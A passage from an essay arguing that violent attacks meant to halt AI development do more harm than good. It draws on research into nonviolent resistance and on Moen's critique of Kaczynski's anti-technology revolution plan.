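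The delay is worth very little, though, compared with what an attack puts at risk. Suppose the attacker is right that superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments agree to stop it, and suppose his attack delays it by a week, which is a generous estimate. People have about 40 years left on average, so a week is about one two-thousandth of what they stand to lose. Even without counting anyone it might kill, the attack therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of an agreement by more than a twentieth of a percentage point. The chance could easily fall by more than that if the public came to associate the cause with firebombs.

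Historical evidence gives this some support. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent resistance campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But they mostly studied attempts to bring down governments or end occupations, and the violent campaigns may have faced harsher opponents to begin with. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protests, a closer comparison, was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't, but only 40 per cent confident that violence backfires.

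Another reader thought even this too confident. He argued that violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. He mentioned the American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks. Others replied that Yudkowsky had been talking about places with functioning police, and that both revolutions were wars for control of a country. Stopping AI would take more than control of one country, so even a successful revolution would be a poor model for an attacker with that goal.

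### Where Kaczynski's premises fail

Kaczynski's revolution also had to succeed worldwide. Moen examines the plan in Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). A small group of committed revolutionaries would wait for a crisis and then bring the technological system in the United States to a halt. This would damage the world economy so badly that revolutionaries in other countries would get their chance. Kaczynski told revolutionaries to have no scruples and to fear nothing, not even nuclear war. He thought they would have an easier task than socialists, who had to build a complicated new society that could later be undone.

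As Moen points out, the plan contradicts Kaczynski's own account of how societies work. Kaczynski argued that no society can predict its behaviour for long, yet his revolution requires a chain of events to go as expected. He also argued that groups which limit their use of technology lose to groups that don't. The collapse would therefore have to reach every country at about the same time, or the countries that kept their factories would dominate the rest. He also wanted unscrupulous revolutionaries to use modern technology to win and then give it up, which such people would be unlikely to do.

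Kaczynski also gave no argument for his claim that industrial society can end only in extermination or domestication. Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu share some of his worries about technological competition, but they think a good future is possible. They recommend stronger international institutions and research on the dangers.

Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to believe he would succeed, because he ignored technology's benefits and excused the hardships of life without it. For example, Kaczynski worried that people depend on power stations that might fail, but not that their ancestors had depended on rain. If industrial life contains nothing good, Moen observes, fighting it is like trying to escape from a concentration camp, which is worth attempting even if the attempt will probably fail. Moen hopes that exposing such errors will discourage some people from terrorism.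 It may discourage readers who were drawn to Kaczynski by his arguments, but probably not those who were looking for an excuse.

A person who fears AI can reject all of Kaczynski's values and still reason in the same way. If he is certain that everyone will die, he may see no harm in a hopeless attack, even though it would take whatever years its victims had left and reduce everyone else's remaining chance of a treaty. Yudkowsky thinks that chance is small, but his practical case against private violence depends on his belief that it isn't zero.
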